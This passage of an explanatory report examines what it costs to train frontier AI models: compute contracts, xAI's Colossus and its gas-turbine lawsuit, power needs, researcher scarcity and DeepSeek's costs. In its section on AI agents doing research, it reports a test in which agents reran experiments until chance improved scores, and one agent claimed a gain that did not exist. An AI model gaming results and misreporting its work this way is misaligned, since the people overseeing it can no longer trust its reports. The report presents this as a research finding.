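The cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it at once and the rest as Anthropic met certain milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Much of the investment may return to Amazon as rent. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of this went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites press reports of the accounts.

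Such arrangements solve the problem of paying for chips but leave the developer dependent on its competitors, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell their own AI models or services. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could serve their own needs first and learn about Anthropic's plans from the compute it orders.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic has begun to lease dedicated data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, including equipment, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* says that banks, insurers and private-credit funds lend this money against Anthropic's promised payments, and that Google and the chip company Broadcom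 take on part of the risk. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

Anthropic's third quarter supports that conclusion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Yet about half of its compute bill for the quarter, $5.0 billion, went to short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic seems to have been limited that summer by a shortage of chips that were already installed and ready to use, rather than by money.

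Long contracts cost less per hour, but they commit the buyer to spending that its future revenue may not cover. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic must pay much of this even if it uses little of the compute, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

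### From the headline cost to the cost of entry

The cost of a model depends heavily on what one counts. GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. Hardware for the whole project, including experiments, cost $90 million, and staff brought the total well past $100 million. Buying the cluster would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much as the final run. The $40 million is a fair estimate only for a company that can use the chips for other work before and after the run. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model also covers only the final run.

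If the developer of the hypothetical $29 million model described earlier spent money in the same proportions as MiniMax, the R&D compute behind the model would cost about $130 million. In OpenAI's proportions, it would cost about $300 million. Some of that would pay for research useful to later models, but the developer would have to find the money before it had anything to sell.

Renting compute makes the first payment much smaller. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute and Z.ai most of its own, so neither needed $800 million to begin. But the lowest rents go to customers who can commit for years. Even Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion in one quarter, relied on larger companies to reassure its lenders, and a newcomer would have far less to offer lenders.

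## xAI's Colossus: buying chips and finding power

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, raised far more money than most newcomers can. Musk founded it in 2023, and it announced $6 billion of new investment in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. When it released Grok-3 in February 2025, the company was less than two years old and had carried out the largest known training run at the time.

xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on chips it rented from Oracle. In July 2024 Musk wrote that the company would build the next cluster itself, because its competitiveness depended on being faster than any other AI company. It chose a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, and named the cluster Colossus. On 2 September Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were running, 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back 122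 days leads to early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the site only in June, so Musk's figure may include some earlier planning. The chips themselves took only 19 days to make ready for training, by Nvidia's account in Converge Digest.

Epoch AI estimates that by February 2025 the site had the computing power of 200,000 H100s. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described it as the largest single cluster, excluding Google's, and put its power at about 300 megawatts. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other run known to Epoch AI. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the hypothetical $29 million model, 200,000 H100s would need 12 weeks for this training, or longer if much of it was reinforcement learning.

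SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025, four times the AI division's revenue. The division lost $6.4 billion that year and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. A second Memphis site, Colossus 2, began operating in January 2026.

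### Why cheap electricity can hold up a model

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a frontier model. On the same assumptions as before, training Grok 4 would take 400 million GPU-hours and about 560 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $45 million, while renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $800 million.

A developer pays for energy, but the speed of training depends on power, the rate at which the site can deliver that energy. A cluster of 200,000 H100s draws about 280 megawatts. With the 9 megawatts that the hypothetical model needs, the same training would use the same energy but take nearly seven years.

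Waiting for power costs much more than the power itself. AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview cited in Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Supplying a megawatt all year costs about $0.7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If generating power on site tripled that price, the developer would pay an extra $1.4 million per megawatt and gain at least $10 million by starting a year earlier. Chips also lose value while they wait in storage.

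### Turbines first, grid later

The owner of a large data centre must apply to the local utility for a grid connection. The utility takes applications in turn and studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. The connection often requires a new substation or transmission line. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a utility or developer that wants a new gas power station also has to wait for turbines. Each of these steps can take years. Competition for connections is also growing. Data centres use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects them to use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030.

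The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis, approved 150 megawatts for the first Colossus in November 2024. That was enough for 100,000 H100s, but xAI had switched the cluster on two months earlier. Until the grid could supply enough power, the company used gas turbines that were small enough to deliver and start up quickly. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a CNBC film, reports that xAI installed the turbines before it had permits and described them as temporary.

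xAI also used its own turbines to power Colossus 2, on a much larger scale. Gaffney writes that the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time, so xAI put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and sent the electricity to Memphis. By July 2026 the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes.

On-site generation also brought a technical problem. Thousands of chips finish a training step together, pause to exchange data and then start again, so a building's power draw can swing within seconds. Owen reports that these swings damaged the turbines at the first Colossus, and that xAI gave up its plan to run the site independently of the grid and kept gas and batteries as backup. Batteries absorb the swings, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* describes a July satellite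 image showing 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container.

On 29 November 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA's grid, which would supply almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA publicly welcomed the project but has not said how much power it will deliver or when. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) adds that TVA has not explained how it will divide the cost of serving the site among its customers. If Musk's account is right, the turbines let xAI start using Colossus 2 about ten months before the large grid connection was ready.

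### The Southaven lawsuit

xAI could run the turbines because Mississippi had decided that portable equipment needed no air permit for up to a year. In April 2026 the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, arguing that dozens of turbines in one place amount to an unpermitted power station. Its side alleges that the plant emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

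The number of turbines was in doubt. In July, Stanciuc (2026) cited emails from regulators in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, while Gaffney gives the regulators' July count as 69. Gaffney also visited a family near the plant. The children say the noise keeps them awake despite a $7 million sound wall, and the parents do not think they could afford to move.

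xAI argued that the turbines were mobile sources, which the permit rules treat differently from a fixed plant, and that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. It also told an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

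On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) argues that such suits are essential when regulators fail to hold polluters accountable.

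The dispute has not stopped the training so far. In July the company said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). By then Colossus 2 had been running for six months, and Musk announced the grid connection before the court had reached the main question. In the meantime, people living nearby have had to put up with noise and, if the NAACP is right, polluted air.

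### How much power the largest runs need

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. These were the five largest by power in Epoch AI's late-November figures:

| Data centre | IT power | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
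| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

IT power covers only the computers, and cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 per cent. The order of the two largest data centres is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second on 6 November, at 946 megawatts. Only about 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

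Few of these sites work on a single model. In April Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, and SpaceX also rents part of it to Anthropic. This makes the power used by one training run harder to estimate than the power used by a whole site. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre tracker in late 2025, it expected the largest run two years later to use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that run would draw about 2.1 gigawatts, or less with more efficient chips. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

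Finding that much power in one place would be difficult. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the largest site would pass 4 gigawatts in the first half of 2028. But the largest site Epoch AI knows is under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have about 2.3 gigawatts when it is completed that year. SpaceX has announced plans for about 13 gigawatts across several sites in 2027, compared with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power across all 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, think SpaceX's plan is possible and have found 3.6 gigawatts under construction.

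A follower needs very little by comparison:

| Training run | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's GPT-2-level model | 8 H100s | 11 kW |
| The hypothetical $29 million model | 6,700 H100s | 9 MW |
| A run on the whole of Colossus in early 2025 | equivalent of 200,000 H100s | 280 MW |
| Largest run in 2030 (forecast) | not specified | 4,000–16,000 MW |

A developer that needs 9 megawatts can rent space in an existing data centre that already has a grid connection. The developer can also reduce the power it needs by training more slowly on fewer chips. Power is a barrier mainly for developers that want to be first, because they need a great deal of it at once.

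### Why the chips sit together

Several small sites would be easier to connect to the grid than one large site, but the chips in a training run depend on each other's results. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the parameters, and none can begin the next step without that average.

If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model is dense and processes 16 million tokens per step, each step lasts about four seconds, and one full set of corrections, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the developer splits the run between two sites linked at one terabit per second in each direction, exchanging the corrections takes 1.6 seconds per step, which makes the run about 40 per cent longer if the chips have to wait. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters in total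 would have up to ten times as much to send. Inside Colossus, each chip has its own connection of 400 gigabits per second, judging by Lockwood's notes on the cluster, so 6,700 chips would have a combined 2,700 terabits per second or so.

A copy of a large model also does not fit on one chip, so developers split individual layers among several chips, which exchange partial results many times within each step. Those chips need to be in the same building, and preferably in the same rack, because short delays add up over thousands of exchanges.

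The once-per-step exchange can cross longer distances if the developer pays for it. More fibre shortens the transfer time, and good software can hide some of it by sending the first corrections while the chips are still computing the rest. The developer can also average less often, as projects that train over the internet do, but then the copies of the model drift apart and it may learn less from the same text. A fault at either site can also stop both. Google already trains across several data centres, and Ontiveros and colleagues call it the master of the technique. A newcomer without that experience has a stronger reason to build on one site, and so to look for one with a lot of power.

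### Was money enough?

The first Colossus is good evidence that a newcomer with enough money can overcome the compute barrier. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 were also cheap to build, if an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus is right. The draft put construction at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual cost, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure cannot include the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with its equipment costs about 14 times as much per megawatt.

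The models have a more mixed record. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the company's index in August, 23 points above the earlier Grok 4.3. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models, at 63 and 62. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was just behind Grok 4.6, although Moonshot had no computing cluster comparable to Colossus 2. By late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, followed by Google.

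In November Musk conceded that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still not out in early December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

A chip shortage does not easily explain the delay, because SpaceX was renting chips to a competitor. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites. 凤凰网 reports that the agreements cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX may have decided that the rent was worth more than developing Grok faster, but it had that choice only because it had chips to spare.

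Software is a more likely cause, and more chips would not have improved it. Musk said that the team had spent six to eight months rewriting its programs for training, reinforcement learning and running models, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets.

xAI had experienced people from the start. It introduced its founders in July 2023 as researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, some of whom had worked on GPT-4 or helped invent standard training methods. Such people are scarce, and money helped to attract them, so the two explanations overlap. Keeping them was harder: Ontiveros and colleagues were already writing about a "talent exodus" at xAI in September 2025.

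xAI also started from other people's published work. Its first model, Grok-1, was a mixture-of-experts transformer, a design Google researchers had already published. xAI trained it with software built on JAX, a free program from Google. Nobody has measured how much time this saved, but without the published design and free software, xAI would have had to invent a design and write far more code before it could use 100,000 chips.

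The site may have mattered as much as the staff. Memphis had an empty factory, and Mississippi let xAI run as many turbines as a power station would before the company had permits. With the same budget, xAI would have started more slowly in a state that required permits first, or in New York, which has placed a moratorium on data centres. If Judge Brown's reading of the rules stands, the next new company may not be able to run turbines before getting permits in Mississippi either.

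## Meta and Thinking Machines: how many people know how

Meta had little trouble with the barriers that delayed xAI. It earns its money from advertising, it has trained large language models since OPT-175B, and its Prometheus data centre is one of the five largest that Epoch AI tracks. It still fell behind in 2025, spent heavily on researchers, and was close to the frontier again by the autumn of 2026. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded, started with experienced people and had to buy everything else.

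### Llama 4 and the price of researchers

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. Critics alleged that the company had trained the models on the answers to standard tests, which raises scores without making a model more capable. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta executive, who has since left, called the allegation "simply not true".

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta then went on a hiring spree with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A single $200 million package would cover chip rental for about seven of the hypothetical $29 million training runs, though the comparison is loose because such packages usually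 pay out over several years and largely in shares. Still, Meta's management evidently thought that more chips would not solve its problem.

### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), a Meta executive conceded that the model did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark led on a hard set of health questions, with 42.8 per cent against 40.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

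Later versions improved quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that by September only two Anthropic models scored higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis' index, although Meta offered it only to selected partners. In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and said it had caught up with the frontier. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives Muse Wonder Full's score as 56, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

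A month later Meta again seemed far behind. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points, while the firm gave 65 to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that day. Muse Wonder is the weaker of Meta's two new models, so the 21-point gap overstates Meta's lag. The scores of 62, 56 and 44 also don't show a decline, because Artificial Analysis switched to a harder version of the index in late October, and its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists two earlier revisions in the first week of September.

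### Better people or more chips?

The best evidence that expertise made a difference is in Particle.news' *Meta Launches Muse Spark, a Proprietary Model From Superintelligence Labs*, where Meta claims that Muse Spark can match Llama 4 Maverick on key abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Methods were improving everywhere that year. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that waits a year needs 2.8 times less. At the fastest rate in their range, a halving every five months, it needs 5.3 times less, which is about half of Meta's claimed gain.

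The new staff may account for the rest. Llama 4 may also have been unusually wasteful, though that would also suggest a lack of skill. Or the explanation may have less to do with Meta, because Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and by early 2026 many developers knew how to train those.

Muse Wonder is weaker evidence, because Meta used bigger models as well as better people. Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it trained both versions at Prometheus on top of larger base models, and it credits the larger models for the better results on unfamiliar tasks. It also describes the previous fourteen months as a "ground-up overhaul" in which it rebuilt its software. The new researchers, managers and software arrived at the same time as more chips, so outsiders cannot separate their effects.

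Meta was not short of experienced engineers in 2025, since it had already trained OPT-175B and three earlier generations of Llama. If expertise was what held it back, it probably lacked a few people who could make the right decisions about a whole training run, or managers who would let them.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). *Thinking Machines Lab*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, links OpenAI's former chief research officer and Alec Radford, a former lead researcher at OpenAI, to the company. In October 2025 the company opened Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models for customers. Its staff had therefore been running other people's training jobs for nine months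 when it released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026.

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the utilisation and rent assumed for the hypothetical model, the final run would have cost about $18 million, less than 1 per cent of what Murati had raised.

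At its release, Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index, the highest score of any American open-weight model, though it trailed the best Chinese models on some tests. Thinking Machines wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today". xAI had used about 45 times as much compute for Grok 4 a year earlier, so Inkling's distance from the frontier is a poor measure of the team's skill.

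Thinking Machines had no previous model of its own, yet it got one of this size to work about a year after it raised the money, so know-how seems to have moved with people. Published work could explain part of this success, because Chinese developers had already released mixture-of-experts models of similar size that a newcomer could study. But Raschka, who writes about model design, points out parts of Inkling that he has rarely seen elsewhere. For example, every block of the model includes short convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours. A team that only copied would have had no reason to risk unusual parts in a full-size run, so Thinking Machines must have trusted its own experiments.

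### What experienced people know

Much of the skill is in judging which small experiments to trust. No developer can afford to test every idea at full size, so staff train small models and extrapolate. Suppose they compare two designs using a thousandth of the final compute, and design B makes 2 per cent fewer errors than design A. But each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's errors by 5 per cent and B's by only 4 per cent. At full size A makes about 1 per cent fewer errors than B, so the small test favoured the wrong design. Larger tests would reveal this, but a single test at a tenth of full size would cost $2.9 million for the hypothetical model, and random variation between runs can hide so small a difference. People who have seen many ideas succeed or fail at scale have a better sense of which tests are worth paying for.

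Choosing the training text is harder still. Adding more computer code leaves less room for everything else. A small model may be too weak to solve any of the programming problems in a test, in which case staff cannot use it to predict how much the extra code would help a large model. Staff also have to keep test questions out of the training text, or they will misjudge the model.

Large clusters need constant repair. Suppose that a server with eight chips breaks down once every three years on average. The hypothetical model's 6,700 chips fill about 840 servers, so one would fail every 31 hours. With 200,000 chips, one would fail about every hour. If staff needed half an hour each time to find the fault, replace the server and restore the last saved copy of the model, the cluster would be idle for about a third of the time. At that scale, staff have to detect faults automatically, keep spare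 servers running and save copies often without slowing the training.

When a model's errors start to rise, the cause can be hard to identify because bad text, too high a learning rate, a software bug and a chip that returns wrong results can look alike on a chart. Meta's engineers tried one remedy after another while training OPT-175B, as their logbook shows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. Finding that setting would normally take an engineer two to three days.

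### Counting the people

How many people know how to train a frontier model depends on what counts as knowing how. Leading a whole training run requires weighing design, data, software and hardware against each other, and deciding when to stop or go back. Many more people are expert in one part of the work, such as filtering text or connecting chips, than could lead a run.

| Method | Example | People |
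|---|---|---|
| Core team | GPT-3 | 25 |
| Author list | Kimi K2 | about 200 |
| Author list | GPT-4 | 284 |
| Author list | Gemini Ultra | 941 |
| Company accounts | MiniMax, 2025 | about 430 |
| Company accounts | Z.ai, 2025 | about 960 |
| Insider's estimate | Whole world | a couple of hundred |

Counting only the core team gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the people who prepared the data or built the cluster. The figure for GPT-3's team is also six years old. Open Signal (2026), a website that names no author, estimates that a team today has 50 to 100 people but doesn't explain how it got that number.

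Author lists, by contrast, overstate the size of a team, because companies often credit anyone who helped. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spends 20 per cent of their working time on a model. On that assumption, GPT-4's list represents about 57 full-time people, and the list for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, represents about 40. But a company may leave names out if it fears that recruiters will target its staff.

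The two figures from company accounts are the yearly rate of staff spending in the Hong Kong prospectuses divided by an assumed average salary of $150,000. They overstate the number of researchers because they include salespeople and administrators, and they would change in inverse proportion to the assumed salary.

The entrepreneur Naveen Rao, quoted in The Blaze, said that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models. Insiders can recognise skill that no list records, but they know their own circle best and may overlook engineers in China. Insiders who sell their expertise also have an incentive to describe it as scarce.

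If 10 to 20 organisations can train a model at the frontier or within a year of it, a rough calculation gives between 30 and 500 people who could lead a whole training run. The lower figure is for 10 organisations with three such people each, the number who did BLOOM's engineering, and excludes people who have left these organisations. The upper figure is for 20 organisations with 25 each, the size of GPT-3's core team, and assumes that every member of a core team could lead a run.

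If 10 organisations each have 200 contributors who are expert in one part of the work, there are 2,000 such specialists. Applying the same figure to all 47 developers in the OECD's count gives about 9,400, although many of those teams work well behind the frontier. Plausible ranges are therefore 30 to 500 leaders and 2,000 to 10,000 specialists. A company that hires ten leaders takes 2 to 33 per cent of the world's supply, which makes Meta's pay offers easier to understand.

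### Less on paper

This knowledge stays scarce for longer when companies stop publishing it. Three years after its detailed paper on GPT-3, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

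Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and the list of companies.

Meta has moved in the same direction. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes Muse Spark as a closed model and a turn away from Meta's open strategy. Even Thinking Machines, which releases Inkling's weights, says little about the model's training data except that it came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

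Secrets still get out, according to Epoch AI, through gossip between researchers, moves from one laboratory to another, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed that the approach worked, several other companies built their own. Secrecy therefore delays a leader's competitors for an uncertain time, and a competitor that cannot wait has to hire people who already know the methods.

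### Can AI agents do the experts' work?

A newcomer could hire fewer experts if AI agents had the same skills. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a post-training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither agent had seen.

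Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out.

The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and scored highest, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to apply the method and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original. This is only one task, but it suggests that an agent can know a published idea and still lack the skill to make it work.

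Two other tests of open-ended research gave similar results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell below the target in a November 2026 test with 25 machine-learning research problems, for which they had 12 hours and access to H100s.

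The developers' own accounts are more favourable, partly because they cover all daily research work, not just invention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. People still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

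Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers added in May 2026, and that it excels when someone else sets the goal. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program 52 times faster when asked to speed it up, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the performance of the weaker model and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so someone still had to find out which results from small experiments hold in larger models.

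Agents have already taken over some of the troubleshooting. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. At OpenAI, teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments have seen attendance drop, and one has stopped holding them. A newcomer can buy similar help, since both companies sell their models, but heavy use is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of model output a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

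The same agents are probably less useful to a newcomer than to OpenAI, whose staff can recognise a wrong answer. Owen and Bye found the inflated scores because they checked the agents' work. A team where nobody has led a large run might believe such a result and base a $29 million training run on it. Agents will therefore probably replace specialists before they replace the people who lead large runs.

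AI models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' choices with the researcher's. It preferred the best model's choice in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a poor decision.

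## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: fewer chips and published methods

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund, had strong engineers but far fewer chips than Meta or xAI. In December 2024 it released V3, which performed about as well as the leading closed models at the time on many tests. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, with long papers on how it had made them. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, about a fiftieth of the number xAI had switched on in Memphis in September 2024.

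### The $5.6 million figure

V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of training it on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
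| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that later analysts doubted DeepSeek's claims about its costs. The standard formula for training compute provides a check on the reported GPU-hours. It gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for pre-training. Spread over the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large run. If DeepSeek had hidden most of its GPU-hours, this percentage would have been implausibly high.

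The figure is therefore believable as the cost of one successful run. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rent. The total leaves out staff, the purchase of the chips, and all earlier research and trial runs. One trial compared 8-bit with 16-bit training, over about a trillion tokens, on a model similar to V3's predecessor, which had 21 billion active parameters. Two runs of that size would have taken about 8 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. In post-training, V3 also learned from the answers of an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that stage can hardly include the compute used to make that model.

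If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full compute cost was between $25 million and $58 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the whole project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

Comparisons with other models also exaggerated the saving. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, or 30 times V3's figure. Llama 3.1 is a dense model with 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At V3's chip rental price and utilisation, its pre-training would have cost about $59 million, 11 times as much as V3's. Most of the remaining difference comes from how people counted costs.

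### How DeepSeek saved compute

That factor of 11 is the ratio of the two models' active parameters. Most of V3's layers contain 256 *experts*, small networks that sit side by side. A router scores every expert for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process that token. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. One further expert processes every token.

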